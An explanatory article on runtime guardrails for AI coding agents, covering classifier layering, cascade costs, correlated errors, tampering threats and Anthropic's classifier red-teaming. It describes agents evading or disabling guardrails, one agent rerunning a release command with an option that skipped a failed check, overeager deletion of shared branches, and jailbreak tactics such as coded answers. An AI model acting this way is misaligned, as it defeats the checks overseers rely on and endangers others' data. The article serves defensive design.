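# Runtime guardrails for AI agents: how layered classifiers work and how to make them resist tampering

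## What a runtime guardrail is and who might tamper with it

A runtime guardrail is a check outside an AI agent's model that can allow, block or escalate the agent's actions while it is running. An agent here is an AI model that acts through software tools, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. These actions can be hard to undo. Yang notes in *AgentTrust* (2026) that a developer can discard a badly chosen word and generate another, but cannot reverse a file deletion or a password leak that way.

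Commercial guardrails often combine several classifiers. A classifier is a model or rule that labels an input or action as acceptable or not, often by comparing a score with a threshold. Even if the combined classifiers judge accurately, the guardrail may still fail, because it is software that an attacker, the agent or the agent's owner may be able to change.

### A coding agent tidies a repository

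Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent to clear stale files and old branches out of a repository and to make its layout match a style guide on the web. A repository is the folder that holds a software project and the record of its past changes, and a branch is a parallel line of work inside it. The agent's model only produces text, so a program around it, the harness, passes it inputs and carries out the actions requested in its output. Each such request is a tool call.

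*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. One user request may lead to hundreds of tool calls. In the repository example, the agent lists the files, fetches the style guide, runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) that move and delete files, and runs the project's tests. Finally, it pushes the result, uploading it to the team's shared server.

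Most of what can go wrong here involves no malicious intent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the guardrail on the company's coding agent, gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. It may be overeager and go beyond what the user would approve. It may make an honest mistake, such as taking a shared resource for a private one. An attacker may have planted instructions in something the agent reads (prompt injection). Or the model may pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic had not seen in practice when it published the post. In one case from the company's incident log, similar to the repository example, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches, and it issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the local copies.

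### Where a check can sit, and what it looks for

The loop has three natural places for a check: what the agent reads, the action it proposes, and the result. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how to trace agents' actions, similarly distinguishes checks before execution, which decide whether a tool call should proceed, from checks afterwards, which are for debugging, audit and repair. Only a check before execution can prevent the action being checked. But the agent reads the result of each action next, so scanning results can still prevent the following action.

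Each place needs a different kind of check. When the agent fetches the style guide, the page should be checked for planted instructions. Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components*, the documentation of an open guardrail framework, describes a scanner called PromptGuard that looks for phrasing typical of attempts to override an agent's instructions and drops the page if it finds any. When Anthropic's scanner flags a page, it lets the page through with a warning to treat the content as suspect and go back to what the user asked for.

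The guardrail has to compare each command the agent proposes with the user's request. Sending the project's passwords to an unknown address has nothing to do with tidying, whatever the web page may have said. Meta's component for this, AlignmentCheck, monitors the agent's output as the model produces it and halts execution if the goal shifts. Anthropic instead removes the agent's prose and gives its classifier only the user's messages and the bare tool calls, because an agent can generate persuasive excuses that the classifier might accept. When Anthropic left in the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier performed worse on a test set of overeager actions. Giving it only the tool calls, without the user's messages, produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

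Code needs its own scanner. In an example from Meta, an agent copies a database query from a popular post, and the query has a security hole. The post contains no planted instruction, so there is nothing for PromptGuard to detect. A third component, CodeShield, analyses the code without running it and rejects each version until the hole is gone. In the repository example, this scan should run just before the push.

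The push could also leak secrets, and whether it does depends as much on the destination as on the content. An upload that is routine when sent to a private destination can be a leak when sent to a public one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes rules on where secrets and confidential material may go, and a lookup that checks whether a push's destination is public, private or trusted.

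Checks on results are looser. When a Claude Code agent hands part of its task to a second agent, Anthropic's classifier reviews everything the second agent did, after the actions have happened but before the results come back. If something looks wrong, the first agent gets a security warning along with the results.

All of this depends on the enforcement point, the place in the system where the guardrail receives an action and can stop it. Toyoda, Leung and U argue in *guardscope* (2026) that a guardrail can judge only the actions that reach this point. A gateway between the harness and its tools receives each request in full detail, but the harness can also start local programs that bypass the gateway. A monitor in the kernel, the operating system's innermost layer, observes nearly everything but does not record the content of the actions.

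### Rules, trained classifiers and judges

The specialists differ in what they look for and in how they decide. A fixed rule matches a pattern, for example to deny any reading of private keys or to ask the user before any recursive deletion. Aravind (2026), in *AgentWall*, built a guardrail for local agents from such rules and ran 14 test calls through it. The guardrail gave the intended answer in 13 and took about a fifth of a millisecond on average. In the one failure, which is typical of the method, a rule against wiping the whole disk matched the first characters of the path, so the guardrail blocked the deletion of a single scratch folder when it should have asked the user. Rules can also miss harmful commands, because a slightly disguised command no longer matches the pattern. Yang tries to reduce this weakness by undoing common disguises before the rules run.

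A trained classifier learns from labelled examples instead, so it can recognise wordings that nobody wrote a rule for. A well-known example is Llama Guard, a language model that Meta tuned to label prompts and responses by type of harm. It can detect roughly the kinds of harm covered in its training.

A reasoning model used as a judge receives a written policy, the user's request and the proposed action, and reasons through the case before it answers. Codex has an option like this called Auto-review, in which a separate model decides whether an action may leave the agent's restricted environment. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the decision is not left to the main agent because its training rewards finishing the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. A judge suits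 questions that depend on context, such as whether "clean up" covers a colleague's branch, but it takes more time and money and is less predictable. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the same tradeoff in automated graders of agent tests: code-based checks are fast, cheap and reproducible but brittle, while model-based ones capture nuance but cost more and can give different answers to the same case.

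These methods have different strengths, so they can't simply be ranked from worst to best. *AgentTrust* (June 2026), a different paper from Yang's *AgentTrust* (2026), reports that its judge alone does not beat rules at giving the exact verdict on familiar kinds of case, and suggests that the judge's value lies in unfamiliar ones. A sensible design therefore uses the judge for cases that rules cannot settle. Anthropic automatically allows read-only tools on a fixed list and edits inside the project folder. Everything else goes to a fast yes-or-no classifier, and only the actions it flags get a slower second check with reasoning. This sequence is called a cascade. In an ensemble, by contrast, several classifiers score or vote on the same case, and the guardrail combines their answers into one decision.

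### Counting the errors

Suppose the guardrail in the repository example rules on ten tool calls:

| | Proposed action | Harmful? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the files | No | Allow |
| 2 | Fetch the style guide | No | Allow |
| 3 | Delete a folder of temporary build files | No | Block |
| 4 | Rename files to match the guide | No | Allow |
| 5 | Run the tests | No | Allow |
| 6 | Send the project's passwords to an outside address | Yes | Block |
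| 7 | Delete colleagues' branches on the shared server | Yes | Allow |
| 8 | Overwrite the project's shared history | Yes | Block |
| 9 | Switch off the log of commands | Yes | Block |
| 10 | Push the tidied code to the agent's own branch | No | Allow |

The miss rate, which papers usually call the false-negative rate, is the share of harmful actions that the guardrail lets through. Four of the ten actions are harmful and the guardrail misses one (line 7), so the miss rate is 1/4, or 25%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the guardrail flags or blocks. Here it flags or blocks one of six (line 3), or about 17%. A single accuracy figure, here eight right out of ten, doesn't show either rate. Harmful actions are far rarer in real work than in this table, so a guardrail that allowed everything would look extremely accurate while missing every harmful action.

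Lowering either the miss rate or the false-positive rate usually raises the other. A lower threshold for blocking might catch line 7, but would probably also stop some of the harmless renaming. A miss rate therefore means little without the false-positive rate and the kind of harm tested. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a paper on the theory of guardrails, reports results for a version of Llama Guard on two test sets. On a curated set of violations, it missed 15% and wrongly blocked 9% of harmless cases. On planted-instruction attacks from AgentDojo, a standard test for agents, it missed 46% at a false-positive rate of 10%. The false-positive rates were nearly the same, but the miss rate tripled because the classifier wasn't built for that kind of harm, which is the practical reason to use specialist classifiers.

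### What a guardrail is not

Safety training changes the model itself, making it less likely to propose a harmful action. A guardrail checks proposed actions from outside the model, so it can catch mistakes that a trained model still makes. An agent can have safety training without a guardrail. Trębacz and colleagues note that in Codex's Full Access mode, the model still has its training to obey policy, but nothing in the surrounding system enforces that policy.

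A sandbox takes away an agent's ability to do something instead of judging how the agent uses that ability. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex by default has no network access and, on the user's own machine, is limited in what it can touch, typically to the current project folder. No argument can get an agent past these limits, but a sandbox can't distinguish harmful from harmless uses of what it permits. In Yang's example, an agent sends out a customer database over a connection the sandbox allows.

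The sandbox and the judge work well together. In a snapshot of use inside OpenAI, reported by Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of 10,000 actions ran within the sandbox and needed no review. The other 720 went to the judge, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. But the judge never reviews anything harmful that the agent can do within the sandbox.

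Some designs combine a sandbox and a guardrail, which makes the distinction between them less clear. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a sandbox that does not contain the real credential for pushing code, so the agent cannot push by itself. A separate service outside the sandbox holds the credential and acts as a guardrail. It checks that each push goes only to the permitted branch before attaching the credential.

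### Evasion, tampering and the three parties

Evasion gets a harmful action past an intact guardrail, while tampering alters, replaces or disables the guardrail itself. The agent in the example evades the guardrail if it phrases a deletion so that the classifier takes it for routine housekeeping, and tampers with it if it edits the settings file so that deletions no longer go to the classifier. Better classifiers help against evasion but do nothing once the classifier has stopped running. Much of the published testing covers only evasion, and sometimes this is an explicit assumption. Yang treats the guardrail as trusted and puts an attacker who controls the surrounding program out of scope, and Aravind does not claim to stop a malicious user with administrative access.

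The distinction between evading a guardrail and tampering with it blurs in practice, because an act of tampering may itself be a tool call. Anthropic's default block rules cover disabling logs and changing the agent's own permission settings. If such a rule applies and the change passes through the enforcement point, the agent has to evade the guardrail before it can tamper with it. Computer security has an older and stricter ideal called the reference monitor, which checks every access, cannot be altered by what it checks, and is small enough to verify.

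The people who might tamper with a guardrail differ in how much access they have, and outsiders have the least. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, define an external adversary as someone who cannot interact with the agent directly but can manipulate material it may retrieve, such as web pages, documents or the descriptions of third-party tools. In the repository example, this could be anyone who can edit the style guide. Such a person can reach the guardrail only through the agent, so they are limited to the agent's permissions.

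The agent itself has whatever access the harness gives it, which for a coding agent usually includes a shell and the project's files. The guardrail's settings may be on the same machine. Codex, according to Bolin, reads its configuration from a file in the user's home folder. Whether an agent can change a file like that depends on the sandbox and the permissions of the account it runs under. An agent may try to get around a guardrail even without a hostile goal. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a command to release software failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skipped the check. OpenAI monitors Codex for attempts to game its reviewer and, according to Trębacz and colleagues, halts a run after repeated denials.

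The operator, meaning the person or organisation that deploys and configures the agent, has the most access and often doesn't need a trick to get past the guardrail. OpenAI lists a Codex setting that removes the sandbox and another that ends all approval prompts. Operators normally have access to the agent's internals, which Kim and colleagues regard as the strongest assumption about an adversary, and the less practical one. Using this access isn't necessarily wrong. Someone who switches off the prompts on a personal laptop may be putting only their own files at risk. It becomes a problem when other people rely on the guardrail, such as an employer or the customers whose data the agent handles.

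"Operator" can also cover people with unequal powers. In OpenAI's own deployment, a central file restricts staff to two sandbox modes and excludes full access. An administrator can loosen these limits, but an employee cannot. When the guardrail runs on a supplier's servers, the supplier keeps some of the control. Microsoft's Foundry service, which hosts agents for other companies, lets only approved customers turn off certain content filters. But a custom guardrail on a Foundry agent fully replaces the one on its model, so if the customer's version has no check at the tool call, nothing scans the tool calls. A customer or regulator who wants to know which guardrail actually ran therefore needs evidence that the operator cannot forge. One candidate is remote attestation, a signed statement from hardware or a cloud platform that identifies the exact code running in a protected part of the machine.

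## Theory: how combining classifiers changes errors and cost

A customer who has proof of which guardrail ran still needs to know how often it errs. If the guardrail contains several classifiers, its error rate depends on their individual error rates, the rule that combines their verdicts, and whether they tend to fail on the same actions.

### Any layer may block, or all must agree

Under the simplest rule, any layer can block an action. A harmful action then gets through only if every layer misses it, but one layer's mistake is enough to block a harmless action. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, therefore measures the two errors on separate sets of cases.

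As an illustration, suppose each of three layers misses 10% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones. Suppose also that they err independently, so an error by one layer doesn't change the chance of an error by another. All three miss the same harmful action with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. A harmless action passes only if no layer blocks it, which has probability 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 94.1%. The combined false-positive rate is therefore about 5.9%, almost three times that of a single layer.

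The opposite rule blocks only when all the layers agree, and it reverses the tradeoff. Two of these layers together would wrongly block only 0.04% of harmless actions (0.02 × 0.02), but would miss 19% of harmful ones (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). A majority vote falls in between. On the same illustrative rates, still assuming independence:

| Rule | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| One layer alone | 10% | 2% |
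| Any of three may block | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| Two of three must agree | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| All three must agree | 27.1% | 0.0008% |

Anthropic's two-stage check for Claude Code blocks an action only if a fast classifier flags it and a slower judge confirms the flag. Such a pair misses at least as many harmful actions as the fast classifier alone, because the judge never receives the actions that the classifier allows. It therefore makes sense to set the fast classifier to flag more actions and rely on the judge to clear the false alarms. Suppose the classifier misses 2% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, while the judge misses 8% and wrongly confirms 5%. If their errors are independent, the pair misses 9.8% of harmful actions and blocks 0.5% of harmless ones.

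Multiplying miss rates also assumes that each layer can detect the harm in question. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, illustrate this with a simulation in which they chose the detection rates themselves. A malicious instruction typed directly by a user gets past the model's own refusals 40% of the time, and past the model, an input classifier and an output filter together 6% of the time. If the instruction is in a retrieved document instead, the input classifier cuts the success rate only from 80% to 76%, because it doesn't see retrieved text. A request for a document that the user has no right to read passes all three layers every time, and only an access check on the document stops it. A layer that can't detect a type of harm has a miss rate of 100% for it, so it adds false positives without lowering the combined miss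 rate.

### When layers miss the same actions

Independence is a strong assumption. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a study of layered defences for chatbots, give the exact formula for two layers that judge the same input. With m₁ and m₂ as the two miss rates, it is:

joint miss rate = m₁·m₂ + φ·√(m₁(1 − m₁)·m₂(1 − m₂))

Here φ (phi) is the correlation between the two layers' misses. It is zero when the misses are unrelated and positive when each layer is more likely to miss what the other misses. The term after the plus sign is the covariance, which is how much more often the layers miss together than they would if their misses were unrelated.

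Suppose two layers each have a miss rate of 10% and φ is 0.5. The square root is then 0.09, so the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%, instead of the 1% obtained by multiplying the two rates. The extra layer still helps, as Alotaibi and Ahmed point out for positive correlations generally, but it catches 45% of what the other layer misses instead of the 90% a designer would expect if the layers were independent.

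Yang converts figures like this into an equivalent number of independent layers by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the layers' geometric mean miss rate. Two layers that each miss 10% and jointly miss 5.5% are equivalent to about 1.26 independent layers.

Correlation weakens the agreement rule too. Suppose two layers must agree, each with a 10% miss rate and a 2% false-positive rate. If φ is 0.5 for both kinds of error, their combined false-positive rate rises from 0.04% under independence to about 1.0%, while their combined miss rate falls from 19% to 14.5%. The more correlated the layers are, the more the combination behaves like one layer, whichever rule it uses.

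φ can mislead when two layers have different miss rates, because it then cannot reach 1. For m₁ no larger than m₂, Yang gives the maximum as √(m₁(1 − m₂) / (m₂(1 − m₁))). If one layer misses 5% and another 20%, the maximum is about 0.46. At that value, the weaker layer misses everything the stronger one misses, so it adds no protection. If the two miss rates were equal, the extra layer would still add a good deal of protection at a φ of 0.46. Yang therefore reports φ next to its maximum.

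The formula also covers only pairs of layers, and the pairwise correlations of three layers don't determine how often all three miss together. It assumes that both layers classify the same input, and Alotaibi and Ahmed note that this assumption fails when one layer rewrites the input before the next receives it.

### Why separately built systems fail together

Having different teams build the layers without sharing anything isn't enough to bring φ near zero. In the 1980s, software engineers considered running several independently written versions of a critical program and taking the majority answer, hoping that the versions' errors would be nearly uncorrelated. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why separate development doesn't ensure this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*.

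Their model starts from a large population of programmers who could each write the program. For any input x, let θ(x) be the share of them whose program would fail on it. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, a later paper on the same model, describes θ(x) as the varying "difficulty" of the inputs. Now pick two programs at random. On input x, both fail with probability θ(x)². Across all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is the average of θ(x)², which always equals the square of the average plus the variance:

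average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If the two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be just the square of the average failure probability. They fail independently only if the variance is zero, which means every input that can occur is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25, although neither coin affects the other.

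The effect is much larger when a few cases are very hard. Suppose that 90% of harmful actions are easy to recognise, and each classifier misses 3% of them. The other 10% look like routine work, and each classifier misses 73% of those. The overall miss rate is 10%, as before. Two classifiers that err independently on any given action still both miss 5.4% of harmful actions, which corresponds to a φ of about 0.49. A third lowers the joint miss rate only to 3.9%, whereas multiplying the three overall miss rates would give 0.1%. Nearly all the remaining misses are hard cases, so another classifier of the same kind would help much less than a check that tends to miss different cases.

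Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies across real inputs, so they tried several assumed distributions. In one that they thought realistic, an average program failed on about 2 inputs in 10,000. Taking the majority answer of five programs reduced failures by a factor of roughly 100, but the factor would have been more than 100,000 if the programs had failed independently. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion took seventeen programs, instead of the five that would have been enough under independence.

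The following year, Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a launch-decision program for a simple anti-missile system from the same specification. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million randomly generated inputs. The programs were good individually, and six never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on a couple of inputs. That was far more than independence could explain, and they rejected the assumption at the 99% confidence level. The experiment used one problem and student programmers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other software. Still, it is strong evidence that separate development doesn't guarantee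 independent failures.

Language models have further reasons to fail together, such as overlapping training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were correlated across models, more strongly among accurate models and among those from the same developer. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a design in which several models check changes to computer infrastructure. If the checkers come from one model family and there is no better evidence, the design cautiously assumes a correlation as high as 1.0, which would make them equivalent to a single checker.

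### Voting and averaging

An ensemble can take a majority vote of its classifiers' verdicts, or it can average their scores and apply a threshold to the average. The two methods can give different results. Suppose three classifiers score an action 0.45, 0.45 and 0.95, and the blocking threshold is 0.5. A majority vote allows the action by two to one, but averaging blocks it because the mean is 0.62. If the scores are 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05, a majority vote blocks the action, but averaging allows it because the mean is 0.38.

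Averaging keeps each classifier's confidence, which a vote discards, but it needs scores that mean the same thing across classifiers. A judge's 0.9 and a small classifier's 0.9 may represent different levels of risk, and a fixed rule may have no score at all. One confidently wrong classifier can also push the average across the threshold, whereas in a vote its confidence gives it no extra weight.

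Neither method can correct many of the errors that most members share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found that three-model ensembles moved towards the average of their members and weren't strictly safer than the best one. The choice of members still matters. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), ensembles gave more correct answers under majority vote when their members were selected for differences in how they produce text.

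Unlike these question-answering ensembles, a guardrail can block an action whenever any one member flags it, so only one classifier has to detect the problem. The difference is greatest on hard cases. If each classifier misses a certain kind of harmful action 60% of the time, a majority vote of three misses it about 65% of the time, and Eckhardt and Lee's analysis implies that adding more classifiers to the vote would make this worse. If any of the three can block the action, the miss rate is about 22%. These figures are illustrative and assume that the classifiers' errors are independent on that kind of action. The drawback is that a false alarm from any of the three also blocks a harmless action.

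### What a cascade costs

Running a reasoning judge on every action is expensive, which is the main reason to put a cheap classifier in front of it. The average cost per action in a two-stage cascade is:

c₁ + e·c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the cheap classifier, c₂ the cost of the judge, and e the share of actions that the classifier escalates. If the classifier costs 1 unit and the judge 20, and the classifier escalates 10% of actions, the average cost is 3 units. The judge alone would cost 20. The same formula gives the average delay, although each escalated action has to wait for both stages.

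When harm is rare, nearly everything the classifier escalates is harmless, so e is close to its false-positive rate. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and the classifier misses 2% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. It then escalates about 10.1% of all actions, and harmful actions account for only about 0.1 percentage points of that. Lowering the threshold to catch more harm therefore raises the cost of checking escalated actions almost in proportion to the extra false flags.

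The designer also has to decide which cases to escalate. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) show that the best possible rule for two classifiers is to escalate a case only if the expected reduction in error exceeds the cost of running the second classifier. This requires estimating how likely each classifier is to be right on that case. Many cascades use a simpler rule and escalate whenever the first classifier is unsure. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that the simpler rule is optimal if the second classifier is equally reliable on all cases, and they identify three situations in which the rule can do badly.

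Escalating when the first classifier has low confidence can work poorly in three situations. The second stage may be a specialist, and sending an uncertain email to a scanner built only for code gains nothing. The labels may be noisy. If human reviewers can't agree on which actions are harmful, both stages may be unreliable, and escalation only adds computation. The data may also shift, for example when an agent gets new tools and the first classifier's confidence no longer tracks its accuracy. This situation seems the most dangerous of the three, because the second stage never receives a harmful action that the first classifier confidently allows. The basic derivation also counts every error equally. Jitkrittum and colleagues say that different weights for different errors are easy to add, and a guardrail would need them, since a wrongly blocked test run is much less serious than a deleted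 database.

Cascades can also lose formal guarantees. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proves this for image classifiers with certificates that small changes to a picture won't change the answer. Combining the classifiers by weighted voting instead can preserve the guarantee.

### Rules that only tighten

Most guardrails can return verdicts other than allow and block. A common design ranks the verdicts by strictness and takes the strictest one that any layer returns. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a guardrail for groups of agents, ranks blocking as the strictest, followed by user confirmation, feedback to the agent, and allowing. *ElephantBroker* (Lupascu and Lupascu, 2026) takes the stricter of the safety checks' result and a floor, which is the least strict verdict the operator permits for each type of action. In its example, an agent's request to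 deploy software to production passes every safety check, but the deployment still waits for a person because the floor for production changes is human approval.

Taking the strictest verdict extends the any-layer-may-block rule to several verdicts, so adding a layer still cannot raise the miss rate or lower the false-positive rate. The rule also gives some protection against tampering. If an agent adds a layer that always returns "allow", the final verdict stays the same, because "allow" never outranks a stricter verdict. But removing a layer, or replacing it with a more lenient one, can still loosen the guardrail.

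Written policies can partly share this property. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a guardrail with a machine-checked policy, allows a tool call only if at least one permit applies, every requirement holds, no prohibition matches and the evaluation runs without errors. Adding a requirement or prohibition can only tighten this policy, but adding a permit can loosen it, so the right to add permits needs stronger protection. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) combines the agent's delegated permissions, its owner's rules and the rules of the site where it acts. None of the three can widen what another allows. For example, a manager's approval can satisfy a review requirement but can't authorise an action that the delegated permissions forbid.

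A judge can clear a flagged action without breaking the tighten-only rule if the guardrail treats the flag as a request for a closer look and only the judge's answer as a verdict. The rule forbids a later component from reversing an actual refusal. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) applies this to systems in which agents improve themselves, so a model's approval can't override a rejection by a mechanical check.

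This is hard to implement correctly. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) requires that no later layer turn a refusal, or a rule to ask the user, into permission. It also lists ways that harnesses break this requirement, such as letting a hook (a small script attached to the harness) return "allow" and override a rule that denies the action. Joshi's own harness failed the checklist item on the order in which rules take effect.

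### Repeated tries

All these rates describe a single attempt, but a blocked agent can try another way to do the same thing. If each try has a miss rate of m and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k tries gets through is 1 − (1 − m)ᵏ. For example, with a miss rate of 5% and 20 tries, the chance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Keeping it below 5% over 20 tries would require a miss rate of about 0.26% per try. Correlation between layers can raise the chance by raising their joint miss rate. Two layers with a joint miss rate of 5.5% would let at least one of 20 tries through 68% of the time, compared with 18% if the joint rate were 1%.

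The true figure could be lower or higher than 64%, because tries aren't independent. A fixed rule gives the same answer to the same command every time, so repeating a blocked command achieves nothing. In the extreme case where 5% of harmful goals always get through and the rest never do, 20 tries at one goal still have only a 5% chance of success. But an agent that learns from each refusal may choose its next attempt better than it would at random.

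Limiting the number of tries helps more than a modest gain in accuracy. If the harness stops the run at the third denial, the same 5% miss rate gives an attacker about a 14% chance of getting an action through. OpenAI limits tries this way by halting Codex runs after repeated denials. ElephantBroker instead moves from medium to strict settings after three warnings within five turns and turns on an additional check by a language model.

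### Rare harm

Suppose 100 of every 100,000 actions are harmful, and a single layer has the 10% miss rate and 2% false-positive rate used earlier. It blocks 90 harmful actions and 1,998 harmless ones, so about 96% of its blocks are false alarms. This share is high because harmful actions are rare, and it doesn't mean that the classifier is bad at telling harmful actions from harmless ones.

Adding layers that can each block an action makes the imbalance worse. Three independent layers of this kind would catch practically all 100 harmful actions, but would also block about 5,875 harmless ones. Two layers that must agree would catch 81 harmful actions and block only about 40 harmless ones. This is much of the reason a confirming judge is appealing, particularly when every block interrupts somebody's work.

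The figure of 40, like the low miss rates, holds only if the layers' errors are independent. Some harmless actions, such as deleting a large folder of temporary files, are likely to trigger almost any classifier. If φ for false positives is 0.5, the two layers wrongly block about 1,020 harmless actions instead of 40, and more than nine in ten of their blocks are again false alarms.

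## Laboratory tests of classifiers run in sequence or together

Anthropic has tested several ways of combining classifiers in a guardrail for its Claude models. The guardrail is meant to keep the models from explaining how to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, even under a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets it to answer what it would normally refuse. Successive versions let either of two classifiers block, put a classifier that needs little compute in front of one that needs more, and averaged two scores. These versions tested much of the theory in practice, but the guardrail judges text and not tool calls, so the results apply to agents only indirectly.

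### Separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained one classifier to check the user's prompt and another to check the model's answer. Either can block the exchange. The training data came from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. In chemistry, for example, it permits listing common medications and forbids purifying restricted chemicals. A language model wrote example prompts and answers for each category, and the researchers produced more by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreaks. When the threat changes, they can edit the list and generate new training data.

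Users see the answer as the model writes it, so the answer classifier has to check the text before it is complete. After every token (a word or part of a word), the classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. Once the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack, or red-team, a prototype. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. No submission got the prototype to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail a model without safety training would give. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which is far too much for a real product.

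One submission at first looked like a universal jailbreak. The classifier had correctly flagged the answer, but a software fault let up to 128 more tokens through after the flag. A guardrail's miss rate therefore also depends on the code that stops the output once the classifier flags it.

On a sample of the red-teamers' prompts, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against the model's safety training alone, 2% with the prompt classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The answer classifier stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that got past the prompt classifier. It may catch a different share of attacks in general.

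An improved version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. In automated tests about chemical weapons, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. It raised refusals of ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

### Judging the answer together with its prompt

Each of these classifiers sees only half of the conversation, and attackers learned to exploit that. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack. In one, the attacker scatters a forbidden request through harmless material so that the prompt classifier misses it. In the other, the model answers in coded language that the response classifier can't interpret without the prompt. An attacker who uses both can make the two classifiers fail on the same case, which a joint miss rate measured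 on ordinary attacks would not predict.

The disguises also make the model less capable. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% under one disguise and 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues are not reassured by this, because the gap between the two scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's capability less.

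Their remedy is an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and then repeatedly checks the answer together with the prompt as the answer is generated. They used the existing prompt classifier for this without retraining it. This change increased the guardrail's computation by 50%, because the old answer classifier was a smaller model.

To compare the designs, Cunningham and colleagues counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, which is slightly less than half as many per query. Seeing the prompt and answer together probably helped, but the exchange design also used a larger model to read the answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate this effect.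 The two systems also guarded different Claude models, though the researchers think this made little difference.

### A cheaper first stage

The next design was a two-stage cascade, in which a small exchange classifier reads all traffic and escalates about 10% of it to a larger classifier tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The small classifier costs about a third as much to run as the large one, and its threshold is low enough to flag nearly all known attacks.

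Cunningham and colleagues report that the first stage accounts for about 77% of the cascade's compute, although it uses less per exchange than the second. The formula from the theory gives the same share. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the first stage uses 0.33 units on every exchange, while the second averages 0.1 units because it runs on only a tenth of them. The first stage therefore uses 0.33 of the 0.43 total units, or 77%. Even if the second stage used no compute, the cascade would use only 23% less, so the designers needed a lighter first stage to save much more.

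The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but much of that saving came from the newer second-stage classifier and a more efficient way of running it, which together would have cut compute threefold without the cascade. The cascade itself accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8, somewhat less than the 2.3 that the formula gives for these rounded compute figures.

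### A probe that reads the model's activations

The cheaper first stage was a linear probe, a classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it guards. Activations are the numbers that a language model computes at each of its layers as it processes a token. The model computes them anyway, so the probe only has to weight them and add them up:

z = W·ψ + b

Here ψ (psi) is the list of activations at the current token, W holds one learned weight for each activation, and b is a learned constant. The result z is a logit, a score that converts to a probability. A logit of 0 means 50%, 2 means about 88%, and −3 means about 5%.

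Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an openly available Google model, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, small for a language model, would need about 8 billion operations, or some 20,000 times as many.

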